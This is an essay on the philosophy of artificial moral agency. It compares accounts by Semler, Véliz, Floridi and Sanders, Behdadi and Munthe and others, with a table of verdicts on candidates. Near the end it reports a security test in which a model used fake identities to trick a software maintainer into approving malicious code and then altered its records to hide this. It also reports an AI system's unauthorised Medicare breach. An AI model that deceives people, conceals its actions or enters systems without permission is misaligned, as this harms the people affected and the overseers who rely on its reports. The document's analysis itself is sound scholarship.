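Semler's examples all concern conscious people, so her opponents can object that they don't apply to a being that is never conscious. John Searle held that an unconscious state counts as mental only if it could in principle become conscious. If he was right, we can't infer anything about such a being from the traveller's belief about Switzerland. Semler can reply that the main theories define belief by what it represents, the behaviour it helps to explain, or its causes and effects, not by feelings. This is a good answer to anyone who accepts one of those theories. To critics who say that people exercise moral agency only in conscious actions, she can reply that people do many things without attending to them, and that we would still blame a driver who hit a cyclist while thinking about dinner.

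For Semler, possessing a concept roughly means being able to use it accurately, which may take more than producing the right word. Someone who can think that dogs are cute and cats are scary should also be able to think that cats are cute and dogs are scary. Someone with moral concepts should be able to tell a moral rule from a convention, such as a dress code.

Pain is a harder case for Semler, because a being that has never felt pain lacks part of what we know about it. She answers that we have two concepts of pain, one for our own and one for other people's. A being without consciousness could have the second concept. It could know that people in pain want the pain to stop, how pain changes their behaviour, and that causing it is bad. She thinks this is enough for it to know its obligations.

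Raffaele Rodogno argued in 2016 that we grasp wrongness through moral emotions much as we grasp redness through seeing red things. He described a blind woman with a device that tells her the light frequency of whatever she touches. She could draw most of the conclusions about colour that sighted people do, but she would not grasp why some colours calm people, because that depends on how the colours look. Semler replies that it would be far too strict to say she lacks the concept of red. She could learn that blue calms people, and even what happens in their brains when it does.

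Semler divides responsiveness to moral reasons into three parts. Suppose a man would injure a bystander if he took the short way home, but would hurt nobody if he took a longer way. He has to notice the bystander, treat the likely injury as a reason against the short way, and change his route because of it. An unconscious being might learn of the danger from a description, or by recognising the signs of pain in a nervous system, and could then give it the same weight in deciding. Semler calls the last part "regulative control", by which she means that the agent would have decided differently if the reasons had been different. This is closer to Fischer's reasons-responsiveness than to what he calls regulative control, which is the power to do otherwise.

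Someone could respond correctly to moral reasons by following a rulebook without understanding them. Semler therefore adds moral understanding as a condition, using a list of abilities from the philosopher Alison Hills. A person who understands why an action is wrong can follow someone else's explanation, explain it in her own words, and draw the right conclusion about a similar case. None of these abilities obviously requires feeling. Wendell Wallach and Shannon Vallor go further and ask for a rich, embodied grasp of the whole of moral life, but Semler doubts that most people have this.

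### Moral zombies

Carissa Véliz, one of the two supervisors of Semler's thesis, disagrees with her. In *Moral zombies* (2021), Véliz argued that a philosophical zombie, an imaginary being that functions exactly as a human does but has no experiences, would not be a moral agent, and that algorithms are not moral agents either. She thinks that algorithms are neither autonomous nor responsive to reasons, because they cannot feel.

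Part of Véliz's argument is about motivation. When we think about doing something, she writes, we imagine the pleasure or pain we might cause, and this moves us to act one way or another. She also thinks a moral agent has to "feel the pull" of moral reasons. Semler accepts that people often decide this way but denies that they must. We sometimes work out what to do while feeling no pull, or while our feelings pull us the wrong way. A judge may find a defendant repulsive and still see that the evidence clears him. This shows that she can act against one feeling, but it doesn't show that she could act without any, because a concern for fairness may be keeping her disgust in check.

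Semler adds that most philosophers reject the theory that people act only for their own pleasure, but Véliz does not have to assume that theory. A man who keeps quiet because he imagines how much a remark would hurt his brother is not pursuing his own pleasure, but he may be relying on knowing what it is like to be hurt. Semler's better reply is that an unconscious being could want other people to do well. It might even have fewer selfish desires than we have, since it would get no enjoyment from satisfying them.

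Véliz also argues that moral understanding requires experience. She thinks we need some sense of what pleasure and pain are, though we need not have felt every kind of pain to understand why it matters. Semler replies with cases in which people understand what they have never felt. Someone who has never been a refugee can see why it matters that another person is one. We know that it is wrong to make an octopus suffer, although we cannot imagine what its suffering is like. A little experience also adds little understanding, since someone who has occasionally been sad would be wrong to think she therefore understands depression.

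Semler admits that these cases do not settle the matter. The people in them are all conscious, so a defender of Véliz can say that they draw on limited experience to understand new situations, whereas an unconscious being would have no experience to draw on. No being is known to have moral understanding without consciousness, and Semler calls her claim that one could exist partly speculative. But she thinks Véliz still has to explain why knowing that pain is bad is not enough, and why having felt some pain would help anyone understand the rest of morality.

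Véliz could answer the first question by saying that an unconscious being would depend on us for its knowledge that pain is bad. If a child asks why she must not stamp on her brother's foot, her father can say that it hurts him and stop there, because she knows what hurting is. An unconscious being could give the same explanation, but it would be like a deaf critic who learns from reviews which performances of a symphony are moving. The critic could become good at predicting the next review, but he would still depend on people who can hear.

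The second question is harder to answer, because much of morality does not seem to rest on what anything feels like. Giving one nurse all the night shifts is unfair even if she doesn't mind them, and we can explain why without describing an experience. An unconscious being could perhaps understand why this is unfair but have to take our word for why burning someone is wrong. It would then have moral understanding in some areas but not in others. Neither Semler nor Véliz draws this conclusion, but it fits their best arguments.

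Semler responds to Véliz with her own zombie example. The zombie has harmed someone, knows this was wrong, can explain why, and offers to compensate the victim. Semler sees no reason to excuse it just because it doesn't know what being harmed feels like. But a zombie, by definition, does whatever a human would do, so it will pass any test of how well it reasons and uses concepts. The example will therefore convince people who already think understanding consists of such abilities, but Véliz can say that the zombie only appears to understand.

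Some philosophers think zombies are impossible, because anything that functioned exactly like a human being would be conscious. If they are right, Semler can't use zombies as an example, but this does little to help Véliz, because a machine that functioned just as we do would automatically meet the consciousness requirement.

Semler's conclusion also depends on which theories of human responsibility she borrows from. She relies mainly on reasons-responsiveness, and concedes that she will not convince philosophers who put emotions at the centre of responsibility, among whom she includes Strawson. For Strawson, guilt is part of how an offender recognises the demands he has ignored. Himma thinks it is rational to censure only beings that can feel emotions like shame, too. And if deserving blame means deserving to suffer, an unconscious wrongdoer could not get what it deserved.

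Semler accepts that it would be pointless to praise an unconscious agent to make it happy, but she thinks the agent could still be praiseworthy for doing the right thing for the right reason. She also says that people concerned with retribution or relationships should make clear that they are not talking about moral agency as such. A retributivist could reply that she has described something that reasons well about morality but can't deserve anything, and that this is not what he means by a moral agent. White's demand for a common theory rules out holding people to one set of conditions and machines to another, but it allows holding both to Strawson's conditions or both to Semler's.

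### One concept or several

A common theory would also be less useful if "moral agent" had several meanings. Semler's thesis sorts theories of artificial moral agency by how they relate to the older philosophical concept. Some authors, such as Wallach and Allen, use the term for a separate concept, that of a machine that behaves as if it were a moral agent. Others, such as Floridi and Sanders, revise the older concept so that machines can qualify. Most, including Johnson and Himma, keep the older concept and ask whether a machine could meet it. Semler places herself mainly in this last group.

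Behdadi and Munthe proposed dropping the search for conditions and asking instead how far people should include machines in the practices in which they normally treat one another as responsible. Semler objects that our relationships with things are a poor guide to what those things are. Suppose a woman gets to know somebody over the telephone and comes to believe that he matters morally, then finds out that she has been talking to an automated system. She will probably conclude that she was wrong about him from the start, not that he has just lost his moral standing. The example is persuasive about what the woman was talking to, but Behdadi and Munthe were asking how people should treat machines, and we may need to decide that before anyone has settled what the machines are.

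Semler does think the concept needs dividing, but in a different way. She distinguishes deontic moral agents, whose actions can be morally wrong, from responsible moral agents, who can also be blameworthy for what they do. Being able to act wrongly requires intentional action and moral concepts, while being blameworthy also requires moral understanding and responsiveness to moral reasons.

Semler's clearest example of someone who can do wrong without being responsible is Lennie, a man with a serious cognitive impairment in John Steinbeck's novel *Of Mice and Men*. He kills small animals and eventually a person without meaning to, but he knows to some extent that he has done something wrong. Semler also includes older children, as well as psychopaths if they know which actions are wrong but cannot fully appreciate why that should matter to them. A lion does not qualify because it has no concept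 of wrongness, and a patch of ice that makes someone slip does not qualify because it is not even an agent.

A critic might say that children are simply responsible to a lesser degree, which would fit Strawson's picture of a child gradually becoming a fair object of blame. Semler agrees that responsibility comes in degrees, but she thinks an action either is or is not the kind of thing that can be wrong. We also call it wrong when an imaginary girl punches a classmate, even though there is nobody to teach. This suggests that we don't call children's actions wrong only to teach them, as another critic might claim.

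Semler's main argument starts from cases where someone has an excuse. If someone forces a man to steal his colleague's dog, the theft is still wrong, but the man is not to blame for it. From this she infers that there could be agents who can do wrong but can never be responsible. The inference is not entirely secure, because the man could have seen moral considerations as reasons and acted on them, and this may be why we say he did something wrong and not merely something harmful.

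It is also unclear why moral concepts should mark the boundary. Semler says it would be unfair to hold an agent to moral standards if it had no moral concepts to understand them with. But it seems equally unfair to hold a psychopath to those standards if he has the concepts but cannot treat moral considerations as reasons. If the psychopath can still do wrong because calling an action wrong does not demand anything of him, it is not obvious why the lion, which lacks moral concepts, cannot do wrong too.

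The division also creates a problem for human cases. Arpaly thought Huckleberry Finn deserved praise for helping Jim. Semler agrees that he responds to moral reasons but denies that he is praiseworthy, because he is a teenager whose moral understanding has not developed far enough. Many readers would sooner reject that condition than stop admiring Huck. An author who wants the same conditions to cover people and machines has to treat such reactions as evidence against those conditions, even if they give plausible results for machines.

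### Whether the distinction helps the looser accounts

Like the Andersons and Floridi and Sanders, Semler separates the moral evaluation of an action from responsibility for it. Her distinction explains how someone can do wrong without being to blame, as Lennie does.

But Semler's weaker kind of agent still needs beliefs, desires and a concept of wrongness. Floridi and Sanders's hospital thermostat has none of these so, like the patch of ice, it cannot do wrong. She agrees with them about responsibility but excludes the machines they wanted to include. She also excludes Moor's first three kinds of ethical agent, because his definitions of them don't require any mental states.

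Semler suggests calling machines that merely behave like moral agents "moral agents*", with an asterisk. This changes only the name. Wallach and Allen could accept it without giving anything up, because their project never depended on the machines having minds. Floridi and Sanders would have to stop calling a program evil, but engineers could still trace a harm to it and repair or delete it.

The distinction changes what counts as a responsibility gap. Semler imagines a bank manager who puts a giraffe in charge of security, which then makes off with the money. The giraffe has done nothing wrong, so the only person to blame is the manager, for a foolish appointment. We could say the same about Matthias's lift, which left an executive waiting but has no concept of wrongdoing. A real gap would need a machine more like a child in charge of welfare payments. Such a machine could wrong a claimant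 without being responsible for it, and the people who gave it the job might bear only part of the responsibility. On this view, engineers could make the problem worse by giving machines moral concepts that the machines don't yet understand.

This is tidy, but it will not satisfy everyone who worries about responsibility gaps. A patient injured by a learning machine wants to know who will answer for the injury, whether or not the machine had a concept of wrongness.

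### The same agency in different roles

We can also keep one definition of moral agency while admitting that machines would differ from us. In *Moral Agents Unlike Us*, Semler (2025) supposes that engineers have built machines that are not conscious but do respond to moral considerations, rather than merely imitating people who do. She asks whether these machines should be allowed every role that human moral agents fill.

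One answer, which Semler calls Indifference, is that we never have a reason to prefer a conscious moral agent to an unconscious one to make a moral decision. This view has some appeal, because if two human doctors are equally competent, medically and morally, we have no reason to prefer either. Preferring a human doctor to an equally competent machine might then look like prejudice in favour of our own species.

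Semler rejects Indifference because she thinks some decisions call for more than moral agency. Unlike the machines she describes, people can be wronged. They also feel their emotions, while the machines have at most something that works like emotion. She thinks these differences matter where a decision involves a relationship or certain forms of responsibility. She does not think that people would make better decisions than these machines or have more right to make them.

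Suppose a hospital has to decide whether to stop treating a dying man, and a doctor and a machine might reach the same decision for the same reasons. His family could still reasonably want the decision to be made by someone who knows what it is to lose a person and who will have to live with having made it. They would probably not care whether a doctor or a machine scheduled the operating theatres.

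This approach lets us take many of the usual reasons for requiring consciousness seriously without putting them all into the definition of a moral agent. It also requires people to make more specific objections. As Semler points out in her article on consciousness, if unconscious robot judges are moral agents, someone who objects to them has to say what consciousness contributes to sentencing. One could argue, for example, that nobody should send a person to prison without some idea of how it feels to be locked up.

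Responsibility is hard to place on only one side of this division. Semler defines a moral agent partly as something that can be morally responsible, but says that some forms of responsibility may require a conscious agent. If those forms include being a fair target of resentment, or owing someone a remorseful apology, Strawson would say that she has moved part of moral agency into the description of a role. Semler could reply that the machine is responsible in the sense her definition requires, because it acts for moral reasons and can explain itself. They would then be disagreeing about which form of responsibility is central, as philosophers of human agency already do.

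Semler's machines would also be moral agents that are not moral patients, a combination that Haksar doubted could exist. Floridi and Sanders thought it "utterly unrealistic", because they took it to require an agent that nothing could affect. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) suggest that an entity can be wronged only if it can consciously register that something is going well or badly for it. On this view, an unconscious machine that could weigh moral principles across a wide range of new cases might have a limited kind of moral agency without being a moral patient. Other things could still affect it, as a collision affects a delivery cart, without wronging it. Formosa and colleagues present this as a possibility worth exploring and do not claim to have shown that moral agency is possible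 without consciousness.

In her thesis, Semler argues that it is wrong to delegate moral decisions to machines that are not moral agents, even if their output is reliable, because what should have been a moral action becomes mere behaviour. The argument seems strongest where nobody reviews what the machine does. But if a hospital committee thinks carefully about triage, chooses a program that carries out its policy and checks the results, the order in which patients see a doctor still seems to be the committee's doing.

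### Existing systems

Semler finished her thesis in January 2025, and it assesses systems from 2024 and earlier, such as the language model GPT-4 and AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. She concludes that machines can be moral agents in principle, but that none of these systems is one because they have no beliefs, desires or intentions and so cannot act intentionally. Even if we counted them as agents, she adds, they would have only a minimal level of the moral competence that moral agency requires.

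Semler tests language models and programs like AlphaZero against two theories of the mind. On Daniel Dennett's theory, something has beliefs and desires if ascribing them is a good way to explain its behaviour. We can explain what an alarm clock does by what its makers designed it to do, but it is hard to explain why a woman is buying avocados without mentioning that she wants to make guacamole. Since one could describe even a volcano as wanting to erupt, Semler holds that the ascription must be useful, not merely possible, and she argues that it is not useful for these systems. On the second theory, a belief is a kind of representation inside the believer. The systems do contain representations, but she finds the evidence too weak to treat them as mental states.

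Formosa and colleagues reached a similar verdict later in 2025, for different reasons. They compare current systems unfavourably with a bacterium, which continually adjusts to its surroundings to stay alive. They argue that a language model pursues objectives set by other people, does not learn from experience as it runs, and cannot revise the values it got from training. The first point proves little by itself, since the bacterium did not choose the goal of survival either. The last would matter more for full autonomy than for moral agency. Formosa and colleagues liken the models to people who grew up under oppression and took on its values, but many such people are moral agents. Keshet argued in 2026 that a model's words have only borrowed meaning, which is another reason for doubt.

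Semler's verdict needs retesting before it is applied to newer systems, especially the part that rests on Dennett's theory. Whether it is useful to ascribe goals to a system depends on what the system does, and what systems do has changed. OpenAI explained the Medicare breach of 2026 by saying that its model had been searching for answers. That explanation refers to a goal, and it is hard to think of a description of the model's design from which the Australians would have learned as much.

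People talk loosely about machines, and said that chess computers wanted to win long before anyone thought the computers had minds. But if explanations that cite what a model wants keep helping engineers to predict what it will do next, someone who accepts Dennett's theory will have to concede that the model has something like desires. That would meet the first of Semler's four conditions, but it would not show that the model had any idea of what it is to enter a system without permission, or could have treated the lack of permission as a reason to stay out.

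## Which entities each account counts as moral agents

Whether the model behind the Medicare breach was a moral agent depends on which account's conditions we apply, and the same is true of a child, a dog or a company. The table below gives the verdicts of five accounts on eight candidates. The child is four years old. The thermostat is an ordinary living-room one, not the hospital thermostat that Floridi and Sanders imagined. The spam filter learns from the messages its user marks as junk. The AI agent is a program that uses a language model to plan and carry out tasks in several steps, such as searching websites and filling in forms. Verdicts marked "stated" are the authors' own, and the rest are inferences from their conditions.

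| Candidate | Floridi and Sanders | Anderson and Anderson | Johnson | Himma | Semler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adult | Yes (stated) | Yes | Yes (stated) | Yes (stated) | Yes (stated) |
| Young child | Yes | Unclear | Yes | No | No (stated) |
| Adult with psychopathy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Left open (stated) |
| Dog | Yes (stated) | No | Unclear | No | No (stated) |
| Corporation | Yes (stated) | Yes | Unclear | No | Left open (stated) |
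| Thermostat | No | No | No | No | No |
| Learning spam filter | Yes (stated) | No | No (stated) | No | No |
| AI agent | Probably yes | Unclear | No (stated) | No, unless conscious | Probably no |

Some of the stated verdicts are very general. Johnson's covers all present and future computer systems, however independently they behave. Semler says that cash machines and simple chatbots do not qualify as moral agents, which probably rules out thermostats too.

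The Andersons proposed their conditions as requirements for a machine to act correctly, not as a definition of moral agency. Behdadi and Munthe are willing to call a machine that meets them a moral agent because it can do right or wrong, but they think this makes it hard even to state the view that moral agents deserve praise or blame for what they do. We normally attribute a person's wrongdoing to that person, whereas the Andersons' machine could do something wrong that isn't attributable to it.

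The AI agent is the hardest candidate to classify. Floridi and Sanders would probably include it because it acts on other systems, works for long periods without instructions and changes its approach when something fails, although the model inside it usually stops learning once its makers release it. It can cite a principle for almost anything it does, but the Andersons require it to have followed that principle, which is hard to check. Semler wrote in 2025 that genuine artificial moral agents were still a long way off, but newer systems may be somewhat closer.

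Dai (2024), in *Beyond Personhood*, tested language models against List and Pettit's conditions for holding an agent responsible. Dai allows that a model might face a choice between better and worse text, and might be able to judge which is better. The doubtful condition is control, which requires that an agent be able to act on its judgement. This objection is stronger against a program that only writes text than against one that can act on other computers.

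*A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) describes a security test reported by the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute. Anthropic's Mythos 5 model researched the people who maintained a piece of software, created fake identities, and tried to trick one of them into approving malicious code. When challenged, it altered its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The model seems to have had a good deal of control over what it did, but it is less clear that it saw anything wrong with its actions. We cannot infer this from the concealment, since a burglar may hide from the police either because he is ashamed or because he wants to finish the burglary.

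### Where the purpose decides the verdict

*On the Morality of Artificial Agents* counts a dog that has knocked over an old man as a moral agent because it responds to people, acts without prompting and learns, whether or not it understood what it did. These conditions suit a hospital that wants to identify the dog and keep it out because it may well jump up at the next old man. If Floridi and Sanders had wanted to know whom the old man could fairly resent, they would have had to ask whether the dog could see his frailty as a reason to be careful. They would then probably have excluded it, as Semler does.

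Two accounts with practical aims disagree about whether a spam filter is a moral agent. Suppose a filter learns to treat a clinic's messages as junk, and a patient misses an appointment. Floridi and Sanders want to find the source of the harm and correct it, so they count the filter as an agent, since it will keep misclassifying messages until somebody retrains it. The Andersons want people to be able to check a machine's reasons before they rely on it. They exclude the filter because it has no reasons to check, only a record of which words tend to appear in junk.

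Whether the adult with psychopathy counts as a moral agent depends on whether we want to stop him or to know what he deserves. If he defrauds pensioners and changes his methods when the police catch on, he easily meets Floridi and Sanders's criteria. Semler leaves his case open because she wants to know whether he is responsible. He might understand morality and simply be a bad moral agent, or he might have such broad problems governing his own conduct that he cannot respond properly to reasons.

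Semler also discusses the philosopher Elisa Aaltola's claim that moral agency requires sharing other people's feelings, not just representing them. Aaltola draws this conclusion from people with psychopathy, who are good at representing feelings but poor at sharing them. Semler replies that their other problems could explain their behaviour just as well. A judge who wants to give the man what he deserves has to settle this dispute, but a psychiatrist can decide whether he is safe to release without settling it.

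Companies raise a similar question. Himma thinks that praise and censure make sense only for beings that can feel pride and shame, and a company feels neither. But Semler points out that a company has conscious members, and someone who shares Himma's view might try to count it as a moral agent because of them. Johnson's verdict depends on whether a company can have intentions, which is disputed. As Fourie explains, Peter French argued that a company's organisation chart and decision rules turn the acts of individuals into a decision of the company. Manuel Velasquez replied that a company's actions always originate in its members, and that we describe it as having intentions only in an "as-if" sense. This dispute doesn't affect a customer seeking a refund, who needs only a company that can pay.

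Purpose does not explain every difference in the table. Johnson and Semler both connect moral agency with responsibility, yet Johnson's conditions, taken literally, admit a four-year-old who throws a cup at her brother. The girl wants to hit him, believes the cup will do it, intends to throw it, and hurts him as a result. Johnson presumably did not mean to include her. Johnson was asking about computers, which her mental-state condition already excluded, so she did not need to say what a child lacks. Behdadi and Munthe observe that neither Johnson nor Floridi and Sanders distinguish moral agents from merely rational ones.

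### Exchanging the conditions

We can learn something by applying conditions designed for one kind of candidate to another. We can take the loose conditions that count machines as moral agents and apply them to people, and we can ask whether every adult meets the strict conditions that exclude machines.

A ten-month-old baby meets Floridi and Sanders's conditions for moral agency. She responds to people, moves about unprompted and learns which noises bring food, and she can cause serious harm, for example by pulling off her father's glasses while he is driving so that he hits a cyclist. If the threshold is that nobody gets hurt, this makes her an evil agent. So is a feverish patient who hits a nurse because he takes her for an intruder. Neither verdict is a mistake if "moral agent" means only a source of good or harm, and the father does have good reason to keep the baby out of reach while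 he drives. But people usually attach blame to the term, and the conditions are too loose for that use. They wrongly include everybody whom Strawson would exempt, provided that they can move, learn and hurt someone.

The Andersons' conditions, which they chose because a machine could meet them, go wrong in a different way by excluding some people who act well. A man with an intellectual disability might be gentle and fair to everyone in his care home, giving his neighbours good reason to thank him, but he would be excluded if he could not state a principle that explains why he acts this way. The philosopher Paulina Sliwa, whom Semler quotes, objects to theories that confuse having moral understanding with "having the ability to articulate it". The objection also applies to Semler's own account, because the list of abilities she takes from Hills includes explaining in one's own words why something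 is wrong. Semler answers that understanding may come in several forms. That would include the man, but it also makes it harder to say what a machine would have to do to show that it understands.

The strict conditions exclude more people than Johnson and Himma may have expected. If determinism is true, Johnson's requirement of freedom excludes everyone. Himma's conditions exclude people with advanced dementia or severe delusions, an exclusion most of us would accept. It is less clear whether they exclude an adult who knows the rules but has never felt ashamed of anything. He seems unable to respond to censure in the way that Himma thinks makes it rational, but many of the people he has cheated would think they could reasonably censure him.

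Psychological research also gives reason to doubt that ordinary adults meet the strict conditions. *How to build nice robots* (Stenseke, 2025) reviews some of the evidence. Jonathan Haidt argued that people mostly make moral judgements by gut reaction and come up with their reasons afterwards. Petter Johansson and colleagues found that people's sense of how they made a choice is unreliable and easy to manipulate, and Daniel Wegner suggested that the feeling of controlling our actions may be a story we tell ourselves later. Stenseke thinks this work suggests that the usual picture of a free and rational moral agent may be "a kind of philosophical fiction" that describes what people would like to be.

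These findings don't by themselves show that adults fail the strict conditions, because most of those conditions concern capacities, and Semler distinguishes having the capacity for moral agency from exercising it on a particular occasion. A woman may rely on intuition all week and still think hard when a doctor asks whether to continue treating her father. But the findings do weaken a common argument against machines. People often dismiss a language model's explanation of its answer because something else may have produced the answer. If Haidt is right, this is also true of most moral explanations people give. To compare the two fairly, we would ask whether the model, like the woman, can decide on the basis of reasons when it matters.

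Another strict condition requires acting for the right reasons. Behdadi and Munthe discuss Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser, who argue that a robot could make moral decisions as good as ours without making them for the right reasons. They think it could never have consciousness, practical wisdom, or the intuitions people need when they adjust their principles and their judgements about cases to fit one another. Every adult has some moral intuitions, but many lack practical wisdom, and they would escape blame if moral agency strictly required it. Behdadi and Munthe point out that assuming a machine could never have these things begs the question.

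### The demarcation problem

The exchange test reveals what Behdadi and Munthe call the demarcation problem. A criterion strict enough to keep machines out of our practices of responsibility may also exclude people who belong in them, while one broad enough to include all those people may let in machines that we have no ethical reason to include. Philosophers know a similar problem from debates about animals. If we say that humans matter more than pigs because humans can reason, we have to explain the moral status of humans who cannot.

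If we want to hold the adult with psychopathy responsible but not the AI agent, it is hard to find a criterion that separates them. Both can state moral rules and apply them to new cases, so a test of that ability counts both as moral agents. Requiring the ability to feel guilt excludes the AI agent if it has no feelings, but it may exclude the man too. Requiring moral agents to be human separates the two, but it also admits the baby in the car, and we would still need to explain why species should matter to whether someone has done wrong.

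Requiring both consciousness and knowledge of moral rules works better. The man meets both conditions, but the baby and the dog do not, and neither does the AI agent if it is unconscious. This may draw the line in roughly the right place, but explaining why it belongs there is harder. If Semler is right that an unconscious being could understand morality and act on it, adding consciousness only to exclude machines produces the desired verdict without giving a reason for it. Himma's view of censure does supply a reason, but it supports some uses of blame better than others, since a company may reform under criticism that it cannot feel.

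A condition for moral agency is not necessarily wrong because it excludes some humans. Nobody rejects a condition because newborn babies fail it. To say that a condition excludes the wrong people, we first need a view about who should count, and this depends partly on what happens to those who are left out. If a woman with a mild learning disability is excluded, she may find that nobody takes her promises or apologies seriously, but if she is included, a court may punish her for something she only half understood. We might reasonably accept her promises and be much more careful about punishing her, but we cannot do both if the same condition decides both questions.

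Behdadi and Munthe admit that they do not know how serious the problem is. They also allow that there may be good ethical grounds for excluding some people we now treat as moral agents. This is disturbing because societies have often excluded people for bad reasons, but exclusion may sometimes be humane, as when a court learns that a defendant did not understand what he was doing.

### Asking about practices instead

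Behdadi and Munthe would rather ask how far machines ought to take part in our practices of responsibility than search for the conditions for moral agency. They think we could do this without the term "moral agent", which would avoid some confusion. People in the debate already meant different things by the old terms, and writers on machines have added several more, including "quasi-responsibility" and "surrogate agency". All the considerations from that debate could still serve as reasons for or against including a machine in a practice.

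Suppose an AI agent that books hospital appointments cancels a woman's scan by mistake. On Behdadi and Munthe's approach, the hospital would ask what the woman needs and who can provide it, instead of the usual question of whether the agent was responsible. The agent might be able to explain what happened if its records are accurate, but it cannot pay for a private scan, and an apology from it would probably annoy her. Somebody at the hospital could pay for the scan and apologize. The hospital would also consider how valuable the agent's work is, how much harm it could do, and how relying on it might affect the way staff treat patients and each other.

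Behdadi and Munthe mention several models for such arrangements. Sven Nyholm suggests that people who work with machines can share agency and responsibility with them. John Sullins compares machines to dogs that people breed and train for particular jobs. Behdadi and Munthe think a developing child may be a better comparison for a very advanced machine, because we expect more of children as they learn. This comparison is helpful if the machine comes to understand more, but if it only becomes more fluent, we would be giving it a larger role for the wrong reason.

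Other writers, such as Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens, would have a person agree in advance to take responsibility for what the machine does. This seems to leave the responsibility gap open when nobody volunteers. Behdadi and Munthe suggest that a state or regulator could assign the responsibility instead. That would be safer for the woman whose scan was cancelled, since the people best placed to prevent such mistakes may be the least willing to volunteer.

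### Blaming people who are now exempt

If social value determines whom we hold responsible, it might justify blaming people we now exempt. Behdadi and Munthe ask whether it would do so for infants and people with grave intellectual disabilities, but they do not answer the question.

Suppose a patient with advanced dementia keeps hitting nurses. If the hospital publicly blamed him, the nurses might feel that someone took their injuries seriously, and visitors might behave better. If social value were all that mattered, large enough benefits of this kind would justify blaming him. Nearly everyone would find this unfair, because he does not understand what he is doing.

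One reply is that we should judge the whole practice of blame by its effects, as Vargas does, and that the practice works best if it spares people who cannot understand. This is probably true, but the patient's protection would then depend on whether sparing such people does make the practice work best. A rule that nobody may be blamed for what they could not understand, whatever the benefits of blaming them, would protect him more securely. But that rule sets a condition on capacities, and Behdadi and Munthe wanted to stop looking for such conditions.

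The rule serves a different purpose when the target is a machine. Blaming the patient would wrong him, but if a spam filter cannot be wronged, blaming it is not unfair to it. The main objection is then that its manufacturer might escape criticism. A hospital could therefore refuse to blame the patient, yet let its staff shout at the appointment system if shouting does them good, without treating like cases differently. The distinction would rest on who can be wronged, not on the system being more of a moral agent than the patient. Behdadi and Munthe's approach therefore also needs an account of moral patients, the entities that can be wronged. Behdadi and Munthe accept that questions about moral agents and moral patients may become harder to separate, because treating machines as partners who share responsibility is likely to change people's views about whether machines can be wronged.

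### The same disagreement in a new place

People's motivations also differ when they discuss why a machine should enter a practice. An engineer may want it treated as answerable to help prevent accidents. A widow whose husband died after an error may want somebody to admit that he mattered, and a retributivist will ask whether the machine could deserve to suffer. All three can accept that the question is now about practices and still disagree about the answer.

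Behdadi and Munthe point out that, on a desert theory, if I volunteer to take responsibility for another moral agent's wrongdoing, that agent is no less to blame. They conclude that anyone who counts machines as moral agents but still wants people to take full responsibility for them needs an ethical argument against desert theories. Strawson's optimists and pessimists have the same dispute about human offenders.

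The change of question is still useful. In the older debate, an author could present a preference for preventing harm as a discovery about what moral agents are. Under the new approach, she has to state that preference and explain why preventing harm should come before the widow's wish for an answer. People can also reach different verdicts about different practices. A hospital could consistently accept an AI agent's explanations, refuse its apologies and never consider punishing it. Facts about the agent would still matter, including facts about its capacities, because the hospital would have to find out whether the explanations were true, and anyone who wondered whether the agent deserved blame would have to find out what it understood.

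### Joining capacities and practices

Stenseke thinks we should not have to choose between capacities and practices. He contrasts a "capacities-first" approach with a "practice-first" one. In the first, we list what a moral agent needs and then check who has it. In the second, we start from what people expect of one another in some setting and work out what a participant must be able to do. For example, we expect things of a close friend that it would be odd to expect of a stranger, so the abilities someone needs may vary with the relationship.

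People may treat an AI companion as a moral agent, and rely on its promises, although it lacks the relevant capacities. A practice-first account seems to imply that they are right. In slave societies, enslaved people had all the capacities of moral agents, but the law and their neighbours refused to recognise them as such. A capacities-first account easily explains why this refusal was a mistake, but it has more difficulty explaining why so much of moral life depends on particular relationships and cultures.

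Stenseke proposed in a conference paper, *Towards a Transrelational Theory of Moral Agency* (2023), that moral relationships include the facts about an agent's capacities but also go beyond them. He now holds that capacities and practices produce each other. For example, parents ask a child why she hit her brother before she can give much of an answer, and being asked helps her learn to answer. As her answers improve, her parents expect more of her. Stenseke believes that similar processes operate over the history of the species, in the development of cultures and in everyday dealings between adults, sometimes keeping the idea of a moral agent stable and sometimes changing it.

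This account is convincing about how children become moral agents. It is less helpful when a practice and the capacities conflict, because describing how each shapes the other does not settle which should change. The practice had to change in the case of slavery, and it seems that people should also change how they treat the AI companion, at least until it has the capacities they imagine it has. Both judgements put capacities first, and it is hard to see how else we could defend them.

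Stenseke does not think that interactions between people and machines are yet stable or regular enough to support general norms like those between people. He would also like machines to make possible new kinds of relationship that we need not measure against human ones. If they do, an AI companion might never be anything like a friend, and that would not be a defect.

### Legal agents that are not moral agents

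Fourie offers a different way to avoid the dispute over moral agency, which is to ask what type of agent an AI system might be. His typology classifies agency as moral or legal, individual or collective, and human or non-human. This gives eight combinations, of which he calls three conventional, three contested and two controversial.

The typology works well for corporations. People conventionally treat a company as a legal agent, which can own property, make contracts and be sued, but they still dispute whether it is a moral agent. Fourie also distinguishes legal agency from legal personhood. A newborn baby has legal personhood because she can hold rights, but she cannot change her rights and duties by signing a contract, as an adult can.

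Both controversial combinations concern individual non-humans. Fourie thinks it unlikely that any AI system qualifies as an individual moral agent, but he wants to allow for AI systems to be legal agents because a system may pursue goals that nobody programmed into it, which may make its actions hard to attribute to any person or company.

The typology does not help much with the differences between the candidates in the table. It classes the ordinary adult, the young child and the adult with psychopathy together as human individuals, and puts the spam filter in the same category as the AI agent. Fourie's proposal also depends on what legal agency would achieve. Suing a company is worthwhile partly because it has money and an incentive to keep it. An AI agent with no property could not compensate anyone, and if the law let its maker pass liability to it, victims would be worse off. In August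 2026, Fourie wrote that nobody had ascribed the unauthorised actions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems to any particular agent. By October, members of the Australian parliament were questioning OpenAI about one such action, which did not require a new kind of legal agent.
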